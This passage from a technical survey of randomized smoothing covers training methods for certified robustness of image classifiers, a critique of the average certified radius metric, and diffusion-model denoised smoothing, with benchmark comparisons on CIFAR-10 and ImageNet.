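The error rate under noise limits the distance from noisy images to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which shows that among all error regions with the same probability under the noise, a half-space is farthest from the noisy points. For any classifier with $q$ above one half, at least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q)$ of an error. Because this is an upper limit, reducing the error rate under noise allows greater robustness but does not guarantee it.

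One network can be more robust than another but less accurate under noise. Ford and colleagues examined an adversarially trained MNIST network that resists small changes to each pixel, apparently by rounding pixels to black or white. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ was 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary network.

One of their ImageNet examples is a photograph of a panda. At $\sigma = 0.08$, the classifier labelled 0.1% of its noisy copies "miniature poodle", which puts the nearest poodle region at distance 0.25 if the boundary is flat. An attack aimed at that label found an error closer, at 0.19, and another attack that could aim for any wrong label found one at only 0.024.

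## Do objectives aimed at the smoothed classifier do better?

Objectives aimed at the smoothed classifier do better when the user needs a certified radius well above zero, but they usually lower plain accuracy. Training on Gaussian noise minimises the loss on single noisy copies, while the certificate depends on the correct-class probability $q$ at each input. Since 2019, researchers have changed the noisy cross-entropy in several ways to bring it closer to the certificate, all of which require extra computation. Most published comparisons of these methods use the average certified radius (ACR), which is a misleading score.

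### Training around an attacked input

SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues, moves the centre of the noise. For each training input $x$, it searches for the point within distance $\rho$ at which the averaged scores have the highest loss:

$$\hat x = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\rho}\; -\log \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[F_y(x'+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The training step then lowers the noisy cross-entropy around that point, $\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[-\log F_y(\hat x+\varepsilon)]$. With $\rho = 0$ this is plain noise training. The search takes $T$ gradient steps and estimates the expectation from $m$ noise vectors, which the training step reuses.

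To see why this helps, suppose the boundary is flat and at distance 1 from $x$, with $\sigma = 0.5$. About one in 44 noisy copies of $x$ crosses it, so plain training rarely includes a copy that the network misclassifies. If $x$ is first moved 0.5 towards the boundary, about one in 6 copies crosses it. Training on those copies pushes the boundary away from $x$, which enlarges the radius at $x$ but shrinks it for any inputs on the other side.

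Every search step needs a gradient for each of the $m$ noisy copies. With $T = 10$ and $m = 8$, one image takes 88 gradient computations instead of one.

Salman and colleagues also tried a search that takes less computation and needs no gradients of the network. It relies on Stein's lemma, by which the gradient of the averaged score equals $\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\varepsilon F_y(x'+\varepsilon)]/\sigma^2$. Sampling the noise gives an unbiased estimate of this gradient, even with hard labels, so the search could attack the majority vote directly. The attack was weak in practice, and they suspected that the estimate's variance was too high. A rough calculation supports this explanation. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, the vector $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$ has length about 111, while the gradient of an averaged score is never longer than 0.8. Reducing the random error to the size of the largest possible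 gradient would take around 10,000 draws.

Salman and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier without noise, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv.

Their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1, and on ImageNet it rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5. These figures are for the best network at each radius, chosen from a large collection, so no single network achieves all of them. Choosing networks by their test results also probably overstates their accuracy a little. Pre-training and extra unlabelled images raised the CIFAR-10 figure at radius 0.5 to 63%, but made little difference at radius 1 and above.

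The gains are more modest for single networks. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) evaluated several on CIFAR-10. At $\sigma = 0.25$, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42% to 57% and lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 77% to 73%. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the SmoothAdv network with the highest ACR gained 15 points at radius 1 but only 2 at radius 0.5, and lost 13 points at radius 0.

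### A certified radius inside the loss

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the certified radius itself into the objective. They start from the error at a fixed radius, which has two parts: inputs that $g$ gets wrong, and inputs that it gets right with too small a radius. Each part gets its own term. If $G_c(x)$ is the averaged score of label $c$ over $k$ noisy copies, the loss for one input is

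$$-\log G_y(x) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{\sigma}{2}\,\max\{\gamma-\xi,\,0\}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}],$$

$$\xi = \Phi^{-1}\big(G_y(x)\big)-\Phi^{-1}\Big(\max_{c\ne y}G_c(x)\Big).$$

The first term is the loss of the averaged scores, so MACER avoids the Jensen gap in principle (though the estimate is biased with finitely many copies). In the second term, $\sigma\xi/2$ is the certified radius of the soft smoothed classifier. The factor $\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$ restricts this term to inputs that the soft smoothed classifier gets right, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight.

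The cap $\gamma$ is used because the gradients of $\Phi^{-1}$ become extremely large near 0 and 1, which would make training unstable. Zhai and colleagues set $\gamma = 8$, so the term stays active until the soft radius reaches $4\sigma$, beyond the $3.8\sigma$ that certification with 100,000 draws can reach.

The radius term and cross-entropy treat easy inputs very differently. Take two labels, the same scores on every noisy copy, and a gap between the raw scores of the correct label and the other one. The table gives the amount by which each term improves per unit of extra gap, leaving out the weights:

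| Averaged score of the correct label | Cross-entropy | Certified radius, in units of $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.30 |

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is close to zero once an input's score reaches 0.99. The radius term's gradient is still more than half as large there as at 0.5, but it is zero for any input that the classifier gets wrong.

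MACER needs no attack but uses many noisy copies. With 16 copies and 440 passes through CIFAR-10, training took Zhai and colleagues 62 hours on one GPU, compared with 83 hours for SmoothAdv and 1.3 for plain noise training. They reported a higher ACR than SmoothAdv at all three noise levels. Jeong and Shin could not reproduce that lead. They found that the MACER evaluation had used 500 consecutive test images. On all 10,000, SmoothAdv had the higher ACR, with 0.544 compared with 0.531 for MACER at $\sigma = 0.25$.

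### Penalising disagreement between noisy copies

Jeong and Shin's own method is simpler. If the network gives the same output on every noisy copy of an input, the vote is unanimous and the radius is as large as sampling allows. They therefore add a penalty for disagreement to the noisy cross-entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[-\log F_y(x+\varepsilon)\;-\;\lambda\sum_c G_c(x)\log F_c(x+\varepsilon)\Big].$$

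The second term compares each copy's scores with the average over copies. It is smallest when all copies agree and the average is confident. For example, with two labels and two copies, the term (without $\lambda$) is 0.73 if the correct label scores 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on the other. It is 0.61 if the correct label scores 0.7 on both copies, and 0.06 if it scores 0.99 on both.

The penalty is also 0.06 at 0.01 on both copies, because it does not include the true label. When $\lambda$ was large enough, networks on MNIST often had the maximum radius at every input and an accuracy no better than chance. Jeong and Shin regard this as proof that $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

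A moderate $\lambda$ gives a good trade-off between certified accuracy at large and small radii. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, $\lambda = 10$ raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22% to 36% and lowered it by one point at radius 0. Doubling $\lambda$ added one more point at radius 1 and lowered accuracy at radius 0 by another six. Two noisy copies per image are enough, so training takes about twice as long as with plain noise. The choice of $\lambda$ also carried over to other networks. On a 20-layer network, $\lambda = 20$ still gave a large gain, whereas the SmoothAdv settings tuned for 110 layers did slightly worse than the default ones.

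An older method, stability training, looks similar but computes the main loss on the clean input and penalises disagreement between the clean input and one noisy copy. In Jeong and Shin's tests, its average certified radius was within 0.02 of that of plain noise training at every noise level. They attribute this to the network having to do well on both clean and noisy inputs, when the certificate needs only the noisy ones.

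### Easy and hard inputs

Two later methods are based on the observation that inputs differ in how much robustness they can have. In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) examined inputs beyond the edge of the certified region. On a CIFAR-10 network with $\sigma = 0.5$, attacks of length up to 5 lowered the average vote share of the right label from 66% to 11% and raised that of the strongest wrong label from 24% to 82%. The network is thus more confident in a wrong label on the attacked images than in the right label on the originals, and these confident regions limit the radius of the original images. SmoothMix runs an attack without a fixed length limit, blends the original image with up to an equal part of the attacked one, and trains on noisy copies of the blend. As the attacked image's share grows, the training target shifts from the network's own averaged prediction towards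 equal probabilities for all labels.

CAT-RS, which Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, proposed, changes the loss according to how many noisy copies the network gets right. It draws $M = 4$ copies, takes the share of correct ones as an estimate of $q$, and draws a number $K$ from the binomial distribution with $M$ trials and that probability (with a minimum of 1). If $\ell_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest cross-entropy among the copies, the loss is

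$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell_{(i)} \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[K=M]\;\max_i\max_{\|\varepsilon_i'-\varepsilon_i\|\le\rho}\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x+\varepsilon_i'),\,\hat y\big).$$

The first term leaves out the hardest copies of an uncertain input. If the network gets all four copies wrong, training uses only the easiest one. The second term applies when $K = M$, which always happens if the network gets all four copies right, 32% of the time if it gets three right, and 6% of the time if it gets two right. This term searches near each noise vector for the version on which the network's scores differ most from a target $\hat y$, and trains on the worst of these versions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $\hat y$ comes from another network trained with mild noise.

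The reason for the search is that Gaussian draws rarely produce a useful mistake on an easy input. If $q$ is 0.999, there is an 86% chance that 150 passes with one noisy copy each will include no misclassified copy. Whether the radius is $3\sigma$ or $3.8\sigma$ depends on the hardest noise vectors, which plain training may never sample.

Most of the benefit comes from this search. On a smaller network at $\sigma = 0.5$, Jeong and colleagues measured an ACR of 0.52 for plain noise training and 0.51 with the first term alone. Plain noise training with the search applied to every input gave 0.69, and the full method gave 0.71.

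### The methods side by side

Sun and colleagues evaluated these methods on the same CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at $\sigma = 0.5$. The training times are from Jeong and Shin and from Jeong and colleagues, who used the same model of GPU, though the settings differ slightly:

| Method | Training hours | ACR | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
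| Plain noise, one copy | 4.6 | 0.525 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| Plain noise, four copies | – | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 23.1 | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
| MACER | 14.1 | 0.680 | 64.7 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 |
| Consistency | 8.7 | 0.716 | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 |
| SmoothMix | 12.5 | 0.738 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 |
| CAT-RS | 25.3 | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |

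The second row is the fairer baseline because every specialised method also uses several noisy copies per image. Using four copies improves plain noise training at every radius, although the objective is the same. At radius 0, SmoothAdv's accuracy is only slightly below that of plain noise training with one copy, but three points below that of plain noise training with four.

Consistency regularisation gives most of the gain with about twice the computation of plain training. The ranking among the other methods is less certain. In five repeated runs on 2,000 test images, SmoothAdv's ACR had a standard deviation of 0.015, more than its difference from MACER in the table. However, CAT-RS's lead over SmoothMix was larger than the spread between their runs.

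### What ACR measures

The methods above SmoothMix in the table have higher accuracy at radius 0 but a lower ACR. ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy, so it combines all radii in one number. Zhai and colleagues adopted it because two such curves often cross, which leaves no clear winner. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR.

Their first objection is that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. A classifier that always returns the same label has the maximum certifiable radius on every input of that class and zero on the rest, and that maximum grows without limit as the number of noise draws per input increases. But the sampling required is impractical. With ten equally common classes and $\sigma = 1$, an ACR of 1 would take about $10^{24}$ draws per input.

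A larger $\sigma$ has the same effect without extra draws. On CIFAR-10 with the usual 100,000 draws, the constant classifier has 10% accuracy and an ACR of $0.38\sigma$. At $\sigma = 1$ its ACR is 0.38, which is below that of plain noise training. At $\sigma = 2$ it is 0.76, twice what Mohapatra and colleagues measured for a noise-trained network at the same $\sigma$.

The number of draws can also change a ranking. Sun and colleagues take two equally common labels and $\sigma = 1$, and compare a constant classifier with one that has $q = 0.9$ on every input:

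| Draws per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, $q = 0.9$ everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier still ranks ahead of the other with more than 200 draws. The perturbed 0–1 risk is 50% for the constant classifier and 10% for the other, so it ranks them sensibly for any number of draws.

Their second objection is that ACR gives too much weight to easy inputs. With the usual number of draws, raising an input's $q$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76. The first change corrects 0.9% of the votes and the second corrects 76%, so each corrected vote adds roughly 84 times as much to ACR in the first case.

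Sun and colleagues then checked whether this bias had affected the training methods. For networks trained at $\sigma = 0.5$, they measured the average size of the training gradient on easy inputs ($q$ above one half) and on hard ones. With plain noise training, the average gradient was 0.45 times as large on easy inputs as on hard ones. The ratio was 0.78 for consistency regularisation, about 1 for SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS.

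The distribution of $q$ shifted in the same direction. The specialised methods had more test images with $q$ near 1 than plain noise training did, and more with $q$ near 0. Replacing plain noise training with CAT-RS raises ACR from 0.56 to 0.76 but lowers the share of images that $g$ certifies at radius 0 from 69% to 62%. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recogniser that has a high ACR but never learns to recognise certain people.

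ImageNet is a partial exception. At $\sigma = 1$, CAT-RS and plain noise training both have 43.6% accuracy at radius 0, and CAT-RS has higher accuracy at every larger radius in the comparison, for example 26.8% against 19.4% at radius 2. With 500 test images, a small drop in accuracy on hard inputs could go unnoticed, but there is no sign of the six-point drop seen on CIFAR-10.

### Raising ACR on purpose

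If ACR mostly reflects easy inputs, then deliberately favouring them should reproduce the published progress. Sun and colleagues made three changes to plain noise training:

1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes, they discarded every training image with $q$ below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on $\sigma$. This left 91% of the images at $\sigma = 0.25$, 80% at 0.5 and 58% at 1.
2. Every ten passes, they estimated $q$ from 16 noisy copies and sampled images with a large estimated radius more often, by a factor of up to about 1.6.
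3. They rotated each noise vector, without changing its length, until the network misclassified the noisy image or a step limit ran out. Gaussian noise has the same density at all vectors of a given length, so the altered vector is as typical as the original. Copies that the network already gets wrong stay as they are.

With all three changes, ACR on CIFAR-10 was 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. Over three repeated runs, the average lead was clear only at $\sigma = 1$. On ImageNet, the modified training scored slightly below the best specialised method but achieved 85% to 97% of that method's gain over plain noise.

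The separate effects are more surprising than the total. These are the results at $\sigma = 0.5$:

| Training | ACR | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.25$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise, four copies | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 |
| Discarding hard images | 0.627 | 68.4 | 59.4 | 49.5 | 29.0 |
| Sampling easy images more often | 0.662 | 68.1 | 59.7 | 50.3 | 31.7 |
| Both | 0.672 | 68.5 | 60.1 | 51.0 | 32.4 |
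| Rotating the noise | 0.701 | 63.4 | 56.2 | 49.1 | 34.5 |
| All three | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 |

Discarding and resampling hardly lower accuracy at radius 0, and together they beat every specialised method at radii 0.25 and 0.5 for this $\sigma$. The rotated noise causes most of the drop in accuracy at radius 0, so training can favour easy images without sacrificing accuracy on hard test images. Discarding and resampling still minimise the noisy cross-entropy, but over a different mixture of inputs. This suggests that weighting inputs equally in the perturbed risk limits accuracy at radii 0.25 and 0.5 more than using cross-entropy does.

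### Comparing methods without ACR

Sun and colleagues suggest two replacements. One is the highest certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, which matches the situation of a user who knows the radius and is free to choose $\sigma$. Their CIFAR-10 figures for $\sigma$ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 give:

| Radius | Plain noise, four copies | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues' changes |
|---|---|---|---|
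| 0 | 81.3 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| 1 | 23.8 | 38.5 | 38.9 |
| 1.5 | 13.1 | 27.1 | 29.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 20.6 |

By this measure, much of the progress is real, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Every specialised method in their comparison beats plain noise training from radius 0.5 upwards, and at radius 2 the best ones certify three times as many images. Most of the inputs that the specialised methods lose have $q$ only slightly above one half under plain training. At $\sigma = 0.5$, plain noise training is ahead only for $q$ up to about 0.65, a radius of 0.19, and someone who needed so small a radius would choose a smaller $\sigma$.

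The other suggestion is to publish the whole distribution of $q$ over the test set. Anyone can then work out certified accuracy for a different number of draws without running the network again. For instance, certifying radius 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$ with only 100 draws and 99% confidence requires a $q$ of about 0.81. In Sun and colleagues' network, 31.6% of test images reach that level, which gives the expected certified accuracy. They would call one network better than another only if it has more inputs above every threshold from one half to 1. Few pairs in their comparison pass this test. CAT-RS beats SmoothMix at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1, but no specialised method beats plain noise training on CIFAR-10, because plain noise training always has more inputs above thresholds just over one half.

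Ranking methods by ACR was common. Sun and colleagues found ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that proposed a new general method of this kind and claimed the best results so far. Seven of them based the claim on ACR without an improvement at every radius. Among later papers, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still analyses ACR, as an integral over the top-label probability starting at one half, while *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses certified error at fixed radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which estimates a suitable noise level for each input, still trains the estimator with consistency regularisation, one of the older training terms, to enlarge the estimator's own certified radius.

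### Which gains in q matter

Certified accuracy at a fixed radius rewards different gains in $q$ from either the perturbed 0–1 risk or ACR. The table shows the effect of raising $q$ on one input at $\sigma = 0.5$, for a user who needs a radius of 0.5 and therefore a $q$ of at least 0.84:

| Change in $q$ | Fall in that input's 0–1 risk | Growth in its radius | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
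| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | no, before and after |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.14 | no, before and after |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.22 | only after |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.38 | yes, before and after |

The perturbed 0–1 risk weights the first three changes equally, and ACR gives the most weight to the last. Only the third matters to this user, so neither quantity is the right target for a fixed radius. Training on the perturbed 0–1 risk spends too much effort on hopeless inputs, and training on ACR spends too much on inputs that are already safe.

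MACER comes closest to a fixed-radius objective, because its radius term switches off once an input's certified radius reaches the cap. Setting $\gamma = 2r/\sigma$ puts the cap at the radius $r$ that the user needs, which gives $\gamma = 2$ in this example instead of the 8 that Zhai and colleagues used. They also tried smaller caps, which reduced certified accuracy at large radii. That reduction would not matter to a user who needs only radius $r$, but it lowers ACR, one of the measures they used to judge the results.

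## Can a classifier vote well under noise without being trained on it?

A classifier trained only on clean images can vote well under noise if another network removes most of the noise first. The certificate depends only on how often the base classifier $f$ returns each label, so $f can consist of a denoiser that estimates the clean image from a noisy one, followed by the ordinary classifier. The perturbed risk and the certified radius then apply to the two networks together. The denoiser still has to be trained on Gaussian noise.

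### A denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, proposed this for people who cannot or do not want to retrain a classifier, such as users of a commercial image-recognition service. They trained a separate denoiser $D$ for each $\sigma$ and compared two objectives. The first is the mean squared error, which needs no labels:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D(x+\varepsilon)-x\|^2.$$

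The second, called the stability objective, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's scores on the denoised image and its predicted label for the clean image. This is the noisy cross-entropy of the denoiser and classifier together, except that the classifier's weights stay fixed and its predicted label replaces the true one.

A small squared error is not enough by itself. Suppose the classifier labels $x$ correctly and keeps that label within a distance $\rho$. It can mislabel a noisy copy only if the denoised image is farther than $\rho$ from $x$, so Markov's inequality gives

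$$1-q \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\|D(x+\varepsilon)-x\|^2}{\rho^2}.$$

Clean-trained networks often misclassify points very close to the image. With $\rho = 0.2$, the bound guarantees a correct vote only if the root-mean-square distance is below 0.14, whereas the noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.5$ has length 28. The stability objective avoids this problem by penalising wrong labels directly. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$, it gave higher certified accuracy than squared error when the classifier's gradients were available.

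For a classifier behind a commercial interface, they are not available. Salman and colleagues then trained the denoiser through other classifiers and relied on the result carrying over. Their certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Base classifier | CIFAR-10, $r = 0.25$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | ImageNet, $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained, no denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
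| Denoiser, no access to gradients | 45 | 20 | 13 | 31 | 12 |
| Denoiser, full access | 56 | 41 | 19 | 33 | 14 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 59 | 45 | 21 | 52 | 39 |

With full access to the pretrained classifier, a denoiser and classifier together nearly matched plain noise training on CIFAR-10 but were far behind it on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues regarded noise training as an upper limit for their method.

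### One pass through a diffusion model

Better denoisers overturned that expectation. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used publicly available diffusion models as denoisers. Such a model trains on images of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where the timestep $t$ sets the amount of noise. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the two conventions have to be matched. Dividing $x_t$ by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives the image plus noise of variance $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$. The procedure is therefore:

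1. Find the timestep at which $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t = \sigma^2$.
2. Add the smoothing noise to the input and multiply the result by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$.
3. Run the diffusion model once to get its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify that estimate with an ordinary classifier.
5. Repeat for all the noisy copies, count the votes and certify as usual.

(These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles the noise. A $\sigma$ of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1, so $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and the multiplier is 0.71.)

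A diffusion model normally generates an image in hundreds of small steps, adding fresh noise at each one. Using this procedure to denoise a classifier's input tends to produce sharp details that were not in the original, sometimes from another class. A single denoising pass gives a blurrier image that is usually more faithful to the original, and it takes much less compute. At the reported 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, certifying one input with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes.

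Carlini and colleagues also examined why diffusion models do better than earlier denoisers. They trained several denoisers on different ranges of noise and measured a fixed classifier's accuracy on single denoised copies at $\sigma = 0.5$. Accuracy was 16% for a denoiser trained only at 0.25, 60% for one trained only at 0.5, 68% for one trained at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and 72% for one trained on the full range of a standard diffusion model. Training on many noise levels therefore gave a lower perturbed risk at 0.5 than training on that level alone, even though the latter matches the target more closely.

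### Comparison with noise-trained classifiers

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, using the best $\sigma$ for each entry. The second row takes the best noise-trained method at each radius, including ensembles and methods with extra data:

| Method | CIFAR-10, $r = 0.25$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | ImageNet, $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 2$ | $r = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 61.0 | 43.0 | 22.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
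| Best noise-trained, to 2022 | 74.9 | 63.4 | 39.8 | 57.0 | 45.0 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion denoiser, unmodified classifier | 76.7 | 63.0 | 32.1 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 | – | – | – | – |

On ImageNet, the diffusion pair is far ahead at small radii and well behind at radius 3. Carlini and colleagues claim that it leads up to radius 2, but their table shows a noise-trained ensemble slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2. Both differences are within sampling error, since the test used 1,000 images.

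### Where the pair's errors come from

The perturbed 0–1 risk of the pair has three parts. Let $R^*$ be the lowest risk of any classifier on noisy images, and $R_D$ the lowest risk of any classifier that sees only the denoised ones. Then

$$R_{01} = \underbrace{R^*}_{\text{lost to noise}} + \underbrace{(R_D-R^*)}_{\text{lost by the denoiser}} + \underbrace{(R_{01}-R_D)}_{\text{unfamiliar images}}.$$

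No part is negative, because a denoiser followed by a classifier is itself a classifier of noisy images.

The points at $-1$ and $+1$ show how much the last part can matter. A classifier with its boundary at 0.9 makes no errors on these clean inputs. For $\sigma = 0.5$, the denoiser with the lowest squared error returns the average clean input given the noisy input $z$, which here is $\tanh(z/\sigma^2)$. Its outputs lie strictly between the two clean points, so even this denoiser produces inputs that were not in the classifier's training data.

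| Base classifier | Perturbed 0–1 risk |
|---|---|
| Boundary at 0.9, no denoiser | 21.0% |
| Boundary at 0.9, ideal denoiser | 5.3% |
| Boundary at 0.9, denoiser designed for $\sigma = 1$ | 41.4% |
| Best possible | 2.3% |

Neither denoiser loses any information, because $\tanh$ is strictly increasing. All the excess over 2.3% comes from unfamiliar inputs, and moving the classifier's boundary to 0 removes it. The third row shows why the timestep has to match the noise.

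For photographs, $R^*$ is unknown, but fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images gives an idea of how much accuracy it loses by not having been trained on them. Carlini and colleagues tested a wide residual network trained only on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer pre-trained on a larger collection. Fine-tuning raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8% for the residual network and from 63.0% to 65.5% for the transformer. The transformer, which was the larger model, already handled unfamiliar images better, so fine-tuning improved it less.

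Results from a more elaborate sampler support this. It takes 18 steps without adding fresh noise and runs the diffusion model 35 times per copy. At $\sigma = 1$, its sharper images raised the residual network's accuracy on single copies from 36% to 54%, but the transformer's only from 51% to 54%. Much of the residual network's error on the blurrier images was therefore probably due to their unfamiliarity. The remaining 46% error is mostly some mixture of the other two parts, which this experiment cannot separate.

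These single-copy accuracies also give the perturbed 0–1 risk, which can be compared with the vote's error. For the residual network at $\sigma = 0.25$, the perturbed risk was 18.7% and the vote's error was 16.2%, well below the limit of twice that risk (37.4%). At $\sigma = 1$, with abstentions counted as errors, the vote was slightly less accurate than a single copy for both classifiers (33.2% against 35.8%, and 49.5% against 50.8%).

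Multi-step denoising can also have its own certificate. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) start from pure noise and let the input guide each denoising step. They treat each step as a differentially private mechanism and combine the privacy guarantees into a certificate for the whole process. They report higher certified and standard accuracy on ImageNet under one guiding strategy.

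### Hallucinated images

When noise has erased the object, the denoiser may produce an image of a different class. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* that training on such hallucinated images with the original label harms the classifier. Their method, FT-CADIS, leaves out denoised copies that the current classifier mislabels. If the classifier labels every copy correctly, the method adds a second loss term that uses harder versions found near the denoised images.

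Their ablation results are more mixed. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma = 1$, keeping the hallucinated copies in the cross-entropy term gave 52.4% accuracy at radius 0 and 31.2% at radius 1, while leaving them out gave 48.1% and 32.5%. This makes sense in terms of the perturbed risk. If 30% of the denoised images that look like cats came from dogs, the best prediction for those images under noisy cross-entropy is 30% dog, and a classifier can learn that only if training includes the ones that came from dogs. Leaving them out lowers accuracy somewhat on hard inputs but increases the radii on easy ones, as CAT-RS does.

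### Training against misestimated noise

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace the unfamiliarity to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. (Covariate shift means that a model's inputs in use have a different distribution from those in training.) If the true noise is $\sigma\varepsilon$ and the model estimates it as $\sigma\hat\varepsilon$, the denoised image is

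$$D(x+\sigma\varepsilon) = x + \sigma(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon).$$

Any error in the noise estimate remains in the denoised image, multiplied by $\sigma$. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised versions grew steadily with $\sigma$. Some of this distance is unavoidable, since even an ideal denoiser cannot recover the exact noise.

The fine-tuning that Carlini and colleagues used minimises the noisy cross-entropy of the pair, with the denoiser fixed. Hedayatnia and colleagues replace the average over noise with the worst case:

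$$\min_F\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\varepsilon}\,-\log F_y\big(D(x+\sigma\varepsilon)\big)\Big].$$

Taken literally, this would allow noise that turns one image into another. In practice, they draw a Gaussian noise vector, change each coordinate by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss, and train on the result. On CIFAR-10, this moves the vector by a tenth of its length. The fix still averages the loss over Gaussian draws, but first makes each draw harder to classify under. SmoothAdv changes the input instead of the noise.

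| Classifier behind the denoiser | CIFAR-10, $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | ImageNet, $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 2$ | $r = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 45.2 | 23.0 | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary noise | 57.0 | 42.8 | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned on harder noise | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary noise gives most of the improvement, and harder noise adds four to six points. These figures come from 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, so their standard errors are about two and five points, respectively.

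The absolute figures should be treated with more caution than the gains. At $\sigma = 1$ and radius 1, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 37.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning on ordinary noise. Carlini and colleagues had 29% to 30% with larger classifiers, and Jang and colleagues had 28%. The reported ACR values also seem to leave out misclassified images. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the CIFAR-10 value of 1.12 matches the certified accuracies only if those images are excluded, and counting them as radius zero reduces it to about 0.84.

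### Certified accuracy in 2026

Most of the highest certified accuracies that rest on actual noisy votes appear to come from diffusion denoisers with fine-tuned classifiers:

| Dataset and radius | Jang and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues | Best noise-trained, to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 68.0 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 39.9 | 46.6 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 23.5 | 36.0 | 30.4 |
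| ImageNet, 0.5 | 71.9 | 74 | 57.0 |
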